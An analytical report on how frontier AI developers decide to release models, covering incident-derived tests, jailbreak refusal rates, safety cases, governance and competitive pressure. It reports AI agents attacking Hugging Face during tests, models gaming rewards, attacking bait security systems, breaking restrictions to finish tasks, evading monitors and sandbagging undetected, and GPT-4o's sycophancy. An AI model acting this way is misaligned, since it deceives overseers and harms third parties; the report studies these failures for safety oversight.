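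Such fixes can cause little delay if a company catches the problem early. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, and undid three days of training. But the checks work only if people act on the warnings. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about training tasks as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff had let the hacking test continue in June.

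Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). This is a little harsh, because the stronger sandboxes are preventive. But much of the new protection detects bad behaviour after it has begun, which leaves little time to respond when hundreds of agents are working together.

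### What the frameworks require before internal use

The companies announced most of these changes separately from their frameworks, which have very different rules on internal use. Google reviews some large internal deployments, while Anthropic must publish an analysis of certain internal models within 30 days. OpenAI requires safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches its High threshold for hacking, and during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold in any area.

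OpenAI's Critical rule is the strictest, because it can stop work on a model that nobody outside the company has used. OpenAI began acting on the rule on August 7, before confirming Astra's rating. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and strengthened the protection and encryption of the model's weights. The restrictions applied to Astra rather than to research as a whole. The following week, extra reinforcement learning on other models offset about 85% of the drop in computing used for Astra-class models.

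Anthropic's 30-day rule sets a deadline for disclosure. Suppose staff begin using a model on March 1, and on March 20 the company determines that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. Anthropic then has until April 19 to publish an analysis, and staff can keep using the model in the meantime under the rule. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it decided to deploy the model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic does review models before internal deployment, but the 30-day rule would not stop a fast-moving incident like the Hugging Face attack, which was over within a week of the first message on the agents' main message board.

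The rule also leaves out internal models whose only new danger is help with biological weapons. That makes sense while access is limited to staff, but it does not account for theft.

Most rules of this kind take effect once a developer has tested a model and knows how dangerous it is, but the incidents showed that the testing itself can be dangerous. OpenAI's research model attacked Hugging Face during such a test. Protections for testing therefore have to be in place before the model has a rating. OpenAI's new monitoring rule partly solves this problem because it applies to any model with roughly Sol's general ability, whatever its rating for hacking.

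OpenAI has also started to base internal access on how a model behaves as well as what it can do. After the GitHub episode and similar failures, it suspended internal access to the long-running model. It then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that could pause a session. Staff replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor, so it restored limited access. Since the Hugging Face incident, the company has committed to running alignment evaluations on models it uses only internally, including those that help train other models.

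OpenAI's September proposal to require safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning continues would go further. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) similarly wanted company frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Developers would then have to judge the risk before the risky activity, as the July incidents suggest they should. But OpenAI had already restarted its large training run on August 28, under new safety and security requirements. Convincing safety cases may also become harder to write. Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' reasoning, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

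### Turning an incident into a test

After the break-in, OpenAI tested whether its models would do something similar again. It put the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, with surrounding security systems as bait that a model could attack instead of solving its task. The safeguards could observe the model but not intervene. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56% of runs. Astra never tried, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

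This is good evidence that Astra is less likely than Sol to cheat in this way under these conditions. Since the safeguards could not intervene, the difference must come from the models. But OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of runs, and even 100 runs with no attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. Sol's 56% is also not an estimate of how it behaves for customers. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

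Astra's behaviour in other situations is harder to predict. After the incident, OpenAI increased its training against the behaviours that had caused it, such as cheating on impossible tasks. If Astra received much of this training, its perfect result may show that it learned to avoid one kind of shortcut rather than to respect limits in general. The AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked forbidden targets in some other simulated exercises, which is a reason for caution.

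When Anthropic tried to recreate the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on the real internet. A test that looks fake may make a model seem more dangerous than it is, or safer if the model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested.

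A test based on an incident reproduces the features its designers thought were important, but the next incident may have different ones. Before the summer, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that contained mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted limits. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain. On July 20, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, including the tests built from that model's failures. The same day, it discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents worked together in evaluations that its reasoning monitors did not cover.

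Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the long-running model and describing its failures, but objected that reducing incidents does not fix a model that will break its restrictions to finish a task. The same objection applies to tests built from incidents, especially if developers train models until they pass. Developers can partly address this by keeping some tests out of training, as Anthropic did with a new measure of biased reasoning. Improvement on a test the model was never trained to pass is more likely to carry over to situations that nobody has thought to test.

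## Judging the safeguards and making the release decision

Testing may show that a model could help someone do serious harm. The developer must then estimate how likely that harm still is with refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules in place. Evidence can narrow that estimate, but whether the likelihood is low enough is a judgement that no test can settle. Company documents often don't separate the estimate from the judgement, so a statement such as "the risk is acceptable" may be a measurement, a preference or some of each.

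### From inherent risk to accepted risk

Google sets out the steps most clearly. It begins with inherent risk, the risk a model would pose without suitable safeguards. It estimates this by testing the model against the capability levels in its framework. If the model reaches none of them, Google accepts the risk straight away, because the model should lack the abilities needed to cause serious harm. If the model reaches one, staff build safeguards, test how well they work, and write an assessment of the residual risk. If the model reaches a Critical Capability Level, they also prepare a safety case. An internal body then decides whether to accept the residual risk.

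For misuse, that body can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, what rival models already allow, and how often people have attempted this kind of harm before. Few past attempts can justify weaker safeguards. This reasoning makes sense for an ordinary crime with decades of statistics, but much less for harm that depends on an ability nobody had until this year.

Google releases the model if the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level", but it gives no figure for that level. It concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Benefits therefore enter Google's decision by influencing how much protection it asks for, which makes their effect hard for an outsider to see.

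To decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways a release could lead to such harm and match each one with safeguards. They choose how to measure each safeguard and what score it must reach. They then compile a Safeguards Report, which includes the remaining risk and any notable weaknesses in the evidence.

To show that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, OpenAI can argue that users will be unable to get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access are trustworthy. It needs at least one of these claims for each plausible known route to severe harm.

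In 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing safeguards by repeating the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, a method it called flawed. A model that refused every question would score zero on such a test, even if anyone with a good jailbreak could still get the answers. Assessing each safeguard separately takes more work but is closer to what an attacker would do.

The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is still a weak point. "Minimize" alone would mean getting the risk as low as possible, and the surest way to do that is not to release the model. "Sufficiently" allows some risk to remain, but OpenAI's framework doesn't define how much. Two of OpenAI's advisers could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

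### Arguing that a model is safe

A safety case is more useful to a reviewer than a list of the safeguards a company has put in place. In it, the company commits to particular claims, and the reviewer can look for false ones.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains a good example, although Anthropic does not present it as a safety case for a single release. In the section on misaligned models, Anthropic makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. Others concern whether the company's defences would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned after all.

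Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four lines of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It considers two of these enough to make the problem "unlikely" and the other two enough to make it "somewhat unlikely". Together they are supposed to make it "very unlikely".

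This reasoning can be sound, depending on how independent the four lines of evidence are. If they were fully independent and each halved the odds of a hidden problem, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 16. But if the same thing could mislead all four, they might be worth little more than one. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would undermine the current tests, and perhaps also what Anthropic believes it learned from earlier models. Anthropic includes this possibility in its list of limitations.

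Outside reviewers have found similar weaknesses. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims needed more analysis and experiments. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can reasonably use that evidence, but a company doesn't have it yet when deciding whether to release a model.

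The evidence can also be limited. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk from automated research because they could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had saturated most of the relevant tests. The sample was small, and everyone in it worked for the company whose models they were judging, although they probably understood those models better than any outsider.

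An argument can also fail because a safeguard it relies on is switched off. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Contractors are presumably easier to trace than anonymous customers, so the added risk may have been small. Still, someone could have checked every step of an argument based on those filters and been wrong about all of these conversations. A safety case needs evidence that the safeguards are running as well as evidence that they work.

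### How well Astra's safeguards resist misuse

OpenAI had to address two routes to severe harm before releasing Astra. A malicious user might get the model to help with an attack, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody asked for. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate classifiers to detect misuse, and investigates suspicious activity afterwards so that it can disrupt the people behind it. Some of the classifiers analyze the model's internal activity as well as its words.

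OpenAI tested the refusals with jailbreak attempts aimed at getting forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

However, an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

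| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success: GPT-5.6 Sol | Chance of at least one success: Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 93% |

On these assumptions, an attacker would need 6 attempts for a 95% chance of success against Sol and 34 against Astra. That is a real improvement, but one person might make 34 attempts in an afternoon, and a program might make them in a few minutes.

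Real attempts are not independent, so the table could overstate or understate the danger. If Astra always complied with 8.5% of the requests in the set and always refused the rest, repeating a refused request would achieve nothing, and the table would overstate the danger. But attackers also learn from refusals and change their approach, which makes later attempts more likely to work. The worst case for the defender is that someone finds a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any request, and posts it online. The average failure rate in OpenAI's tests would then be a poor guide to how often people using the trick succeed.

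The 8.5% figure also depends on which requests OpenAI chose. Harder jailbreaks would give a higher figure, and ordinary misuse by people with no special skill would probably give a lower one. One forbidden answer does not amount to a cyberattack, since an attacker may need many and has to get each of them past the refusals.

The other layers matter in large part because an attacker needs many answers, and each request gives OpenAI another chance to notice what the attacker is doing. For Astra, OpenAI made its safeguards better at tracking misuse across conversations, so splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces is less likely to work. If OpenAI judges an account to be high-risk, the model also refuses a broader range of requests from that account. OpenAI retests jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and has a team on call around the clock to deal with new ones.

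Some invented figures show how much a second layer could add. If a classifier blocked 90% of the harmful answers that got past Astra's refusals, the chance of success per attempt would fall from 8.5% to 0.85%. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeded would fall from 59% to about 8%. But a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals may also get past the classifier. If the classifier blocked only half of those answers, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 35%. The benefit of a second layer therefore depends on how well it works against the attacks that beat the first, and a good average score doesn't establish that.

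Stricter filters also stop more legitimate work, because almost all users are harmless. Suppose 100 requests in a million are malicious, and a filter catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the legitimate ones. It would stop about 10,000 legitimate requests, which would be more than 99% of all the requests it stopped. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run. Erring on the side of strictness was sensible, because a company can loosen a filter more easily than it can undo a cyberattack.

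### When the model itself is the risk

For the second route, OpenAI relies mainly on training Astra to respect limits, with monitoring as a backup. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For developers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops.

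OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but there is reason to discount it because, according to the same announcement, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. It also went undetected when it deliberately did badly in evaluations.

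Fewer flags could therefore mean that Astra behaves better, that its misbehaviour is harder for the monitor to detect, or both. OpenAI pointed out that the evasion happened mostly when testers had asked for it, and that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol across its alignment tests. Better behaviour probably explains most of the reduction. But the safety argument treats good behaviour and monitoring as two layers of protection, and part of the evidence for good behaviour comes from the monitoring.

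On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The published results are strong evidence that Astra was better protected than Sol, but weaker evidence that the protection was sufficient. Astra was also much more dangerous than Sol, and neither refusal rate measures how often an attacker would get past every layer of safeguards at once. Besides relying on refusals, OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

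### Who makes the decision

All three companies separate the people who assess a model from those who make the final decision, but they give their boards different roles.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, and usually trusted outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision; in one special case they must approve the report |
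| Google | Internal and external experts, as needed | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Not specified in the current framework |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can influence a release decision but cannot veto it. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can reject its recommendations. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot delay a release by failing to reach a view. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. One person can therefore approve a release, and only the board can stop it against that person's wishes.

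One argument for letting the chief executive decide is that they can't blame a committee afterwards. Another is that a group with a veto might use it to avoid ever being responsible for a disaster. But the advisers owe their positions to the chief executive, whom they may have to contradict. OpenAI partly makes up for this by recording the group's decisions and reasoning and letting employees request a summary. Its public announcement of the Astra decision gave the company's conclusion but not the group's recommendation.

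Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's policy. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on a Risk Report and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. Presumably either could refuse, although the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The officer also approves relevant decisions about individual models, which matters because Anthropic releases models between Risk Reports.

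The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, now has a weaker role in these decisions under Anthropic's written policy. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of the frameworks, based on version 2.2 of the policy, found that release decisions went to the board and the Trust before the company moved forward. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer approve the Risk Report and then promptly share their decision with the board and the Trust. Those two bodies have to approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

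The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers, and it can require an external review of any Risk Report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and should at least do so next time. This seems like good advice, because an independent review would give the Trust something to compare with management's account.

Google's decision-makers are the hardest to identify. The Future of Life Institute named three bodies that might approve a response when a model triggered a warning: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. But it had to take those names from version 2.0 of Google's framework, published in February 2025. In the current version, Google describes its governance as well established and comprehensive but doesn't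 name any body. The same councils may well still be in charge.

### Weighing the risks against the benefits

Of the three developers, only Anthropic requires itself to publish an explicit comparison of risks and benefits, which it calls a risk-benefit determination. Each determination covers all the models in a Risk Report, so Anthropic does not have to write a new one for each release.

In the August report, Anthropic rated the risks in words. It called the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. It also rated the risks from automated research and from new chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but was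 not broadly slowing development.

Anthropic later explained that it gave the higher misalignment rating because it had become less certain after the summer's hacking incidents. A rating of "low" can therefore mean that Anthropic has good evidence of a small risk, or that it is less sure than before that the risk is tiny. More testing could help with uncertainty, but a risk the company already understands would need better safeguards.

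The benefits are even harder to compare with a particular risk. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic grouped the benefits of operating as a frontier AI company into supporting especially beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices feasible, and informing the world about the technology. It discussed these benefits over several pages, but the overall risk assessment and the determination that followed took up less than one page.

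These may be good reasons for Anthropic to exist, but they don't help much with deciding when to release a model. They would apply about equally to a model released today and the same model released two months later with better safeguards. A release decision requires comparing the extra benefit of releasing now with the extra risk.

Other developers leave still more room for judgement. The Future of Life Institute observed that xAI's framework allowed the company to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risks identified by a particular benchmark. This can be reasonable, since benchmarks are often wrong. But without a rule about how large the benefits have to be, the company can release a model that fails the company's own test.

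### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows what a more explicit comparison might look like. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 0.5% chance of causing $200 billion in harm, which is roughly the scale that OpenAI calls severe. A delay to improve the safeguards would reduce the chance to 0.2%. The expected harm avoided is:

(0.5% − 0.2%) × $200 billion = $600 million

Before any other effects, the delay is worthwhile if it costs less than $600 million. Suppose it would cost $300 million in lost revenue and lost benefits to users. The company should then wait, but different guesses about the probabilities can change the answer:

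| Chance of harm if released now | Chance after the delay | Expected harm avoided | Worth $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | $6 billion | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | $600 million | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | $200 million | No |
| 0.05% | 0.02% | $60 million | No |

If the delay costs $300 million, it has to reduce the chance of harm by at least 0.15 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is too small a difference for anyone to measure.

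When the possible harm is this large, a small chance that the company has badly underestimated the risk can matter more than its most likely estimate. Suppose it believes the last row of the table is probably right, but sees a one in ten chance that the first row is. The expected harm avoided is then 90% of $60 million plus 10% of $6 billion, or $654 million. That makes the delay worthwhile, even though it wouldn't be if the company used only the most likely figures. This is a reason to take Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" seriously, even if only its confidence changed.

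The calculation omits the harm from a delay, which might leave defenders without a tool for fixing their systems or make patients wait longer for a drug. Harms such as mass death are also hard to express in dollars, and society can't recover from some of them. The company would pay most of the $300 million, while other people would suffer most of the $200 billion in harm. A company that counted only its own losses could reasonably conclude that it should release the model in every row except perhaps the first.

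### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI made a release decision that went wrong even though most of its metrics looked good. It updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI explained the decision the following week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update's automated test results had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it.

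OpenAI had to choose between the figures and the testers' unease, and it went with the figures. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call". The company finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

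The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery, so a more flattering model might do better. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy under control. So it had partly trained the model to win users' approval, then taken their approval as evidence that the model was ready. The testers were vague, but their judgement did not depend on users' approval.

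OpenAI changed its launch process in response. It committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch. This applies even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned to:

- add tests for sycophancy;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let some users volunteer to try new versions early;
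- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

These changes were sensible, but blocking a launch whenever a tester feels uneasy would be impractical, because experts often have vague doubts and many prove unfounded. It would be better to delay the launch long enough to find out what is bothering the testers. With GPT-4o, a few days of asking testers for examples might have been enough to identify the problem and write a test for it.

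OpenAI's main safety procedure, the Preparedness Framework, would probably not have caught the problem. It applies to a minor update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and sycophancy is not one of its tracked dangers. OpenAI could correct this mistake quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. It could withdraw Astra in the same way, but that would not repair a power grid that someone had already attacked using the model.

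## How competition between developers enters the decision

If a rival releases an equally dangerous model while a company delays its own, the risk stays much the same and the company loses customers for little gain in safety. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all allow for this in their frameworks. Anthropic went furthest in February 2026, when it dropped an earlier promise to stop if it could not make its models safe enough.

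### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic argues in the introduction to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to plan for.

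The argument depends on four claims: that total risk depends on every developer, that rivals would carry on, that their safeguards may be weaker, and that a company that falls behind loses its influence.

Total risk depends on every developer, but how much one developer's pause would reduce it depends on the type of danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model provides it, so removing one of several similar models may change little. With loss of control, each developer adds another chance of an accident. Suppose three companies each have an independent 2% chance of a catastrophic loss of control. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 5.9% (1 − 0.98³), and it falls to 4.0% if one company pauses. But if the pause led the other two to rush and raised their chances to 3% each, the total would return to 5.9%.

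A developer considering a pause has to guess whether its rivals would carry on. A long pause would harm a leading company so much that others might take it as proof of real danger. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the AI policy institute GovAI, thought a pause could have spurred action on the wider problem. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), disagreed. He argued that in the current political climate, a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire staff.

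Karnofsky also rejects the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would rather hold back together than race, but each fears that the other will defect. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, so setting an example would not persuade them to pause. Nobody has tried a long pause, so neither side has much evidence. However, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of two leading rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September. If they meant it, Anthropic might have had a chance of getting them to join a pause by offering to extend it if they did.

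The claim about weaker safeguards depends on which rival gains the lead. Some developers, such as DeepSeek, had no published safety framework in November 2025, so Anthropic would have good reason to worry about losing the lead to one of them. But if Anthropic stopped tomorrow, the lead would more likely pass to OpenAI or Google, which have frameworks roughly comparable to its own. Companies are also poor judges of their own carefulness. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, and Anthropic itself had break-ins during tests and unfiltered contractor chats.

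A company that falls behind does lose influence. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. The strategy works best for the leading company, but Amodei concedes that it also works to some extent for a company that is behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore pulls its rivals towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices. That is a bad trade-off if, as Mowshowitz believes, Anthropic's own practices are still woefully inadequate.

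A company that paused could also keep studying the models it already had. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If so, researchers could do useful safety work for some time without a stronger model. Their findings would become less useful once rivals' newer models began to fail in unfamiliar ways, but that would probably take more than a few weeks.

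An argument built on these claims justifies some caution about pausing. It is a good reason not to promise to stop for as long as it takes, whatever other developers do, but it doesn't rule out stopping for six weeks, since a company would rarely lose its place at the frontier in that time. A company could also use the argument to justify continuing at any level of danger, as long as it had a rival.

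### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

A footnote in the earlier RSP made an exception to what many readers believed was a promise to stop if Anthropic could not keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund recount that the original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version of the policy was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

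Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to strong future safeguards but could relax them if rivals did not keep up. Now it starts with the safeguards it already has and a set of public goals, and it promises to go further only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. For example, protection at RAND's level 4, meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model, used to be a commitment for Anthropic's future models and is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

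Anthropic explained that its test results were too ambiguous to convince outsiders that there was a danger, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company would struggle to meet the highest requirements. It cited RAND's judgement that security level 5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the policy's old structure by defining its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it decided this would undermine the policy's purpose.

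Karnofsky also argued that the old rule put pressure on the people assessing the risk, because a company that has to stop once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold has a reason not to declare it. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build security against foreign states in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Ambitious but achievable goals had worked better, as with the filters against biological misuse. He also maintained that a company pausing alone had never been a core aim of such policies.

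Some critics, however, recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as a way of binding the company in advance, and one objected that people had made career decisions on that understanding. Karnofsky answered that there might be some truth in such complaints but that few people had given specifics. Critics also argued that a company that can rewrite a promise when it becomes hard to keep has not really made one. They have a point about the impression Anthropic gave, regardless of what the footnote allowed. Williams and Freund agreed that the company had failed to correct that impression.

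Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise and stopped when necessary, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They preferred dropping it openly, because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to argue that it was adding little risk. They also valued the new Risk Reports, particularly for covering models used only inside the company.

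They still worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because disclosing high risk in a report would draw less attention than breaking a promise. They also worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. And if the problem is that no company can act alone, they thought, Anthropic should by its own reasoning push harder for regulation than it had.

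Anthropic has since shown that it can hold back without the old promise. In April it added a statement that it might pause even where the policy does not require it, and by the end of November it had delayed a training run and paused the general release of new frontier models. But Anthropic chose when to act and for how long, and outsiders could not have used the policy to demand either measure.

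### How small additions produce a large risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a company's model adds to the risk other developers' models already pose. A company can use this concept to argue that a dangerous model is acceptable because the danger would exist anyway.

Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 1% without AI and 4% once attackers can use a capable model. If three companies release equally capable models, each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would change nothing, since attackers would switch to the other two. Each model's marginal risk is then zero, even though the three together have quadrupled the chance of an attack.

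The total can also climb in small steps. In this invented sequence, each company releases a model slightly more dangerous than the last one on the market:

| Latest release | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase over the previous release | Increase over a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | – | – |
| Company A | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Company B | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
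| Company C | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Company A again | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Company B again | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Company C again | 4.0% | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |

No release adds more than half a percentage point, but the chance of an attack still quadruples. A company that used a fixed baseline would see the whole increase.

Marginal reasoning is sometimes right. If thousands of people have already downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall it, and a similar model behind good filters may add very little danger. It is less convincing when other developers could still withdraw their models. Anthropic's definition refers to the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can avoid the risk from the other's models on its own, but the two companies could reduce both risks by acting together.

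### What Anthropic requires of itself

The RSP has extra rules for cases where Anthropic decides that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk. Its Risk Report must then cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment;
- any benefits of keeping its models available or building stronger ones;
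- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

These rules are useful because they would make it embarrassing for Anthropic to rely on the comparison, but they don't forbid it. Anthropic itself judges whether the risk is high and whether the comparison played a major role. In August, the company rated the catastrophic risks from its models as low, so it had little need for the comparison.

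An appendix to the RSP describes what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
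| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed to do so |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying |

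Neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay covers the situation it fears most, a close race with a careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are about to reach the threshold, and one competitor has poor safeguards. The promises would not apply, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and not all its competitors would be careful. A secretive competitor could have the same effect, because Anthropic needs good evidence about models that a rival may be using only internally.

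Anthropic's promise to wait when it is ahead also expires. If the company had a six-month lead and its rivals kept up their pace, it would have to wait about six months at most, whether or not it had made the model safe by then. But Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. Karnofsky described these commitments as a signal of intentions, with fairly small benefits and drawbacks, which seems accurate.

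### OpenAI's and Google's versions

OpenAI kept its requirements but gave itself a way to relax them. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for a danger if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also:

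- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
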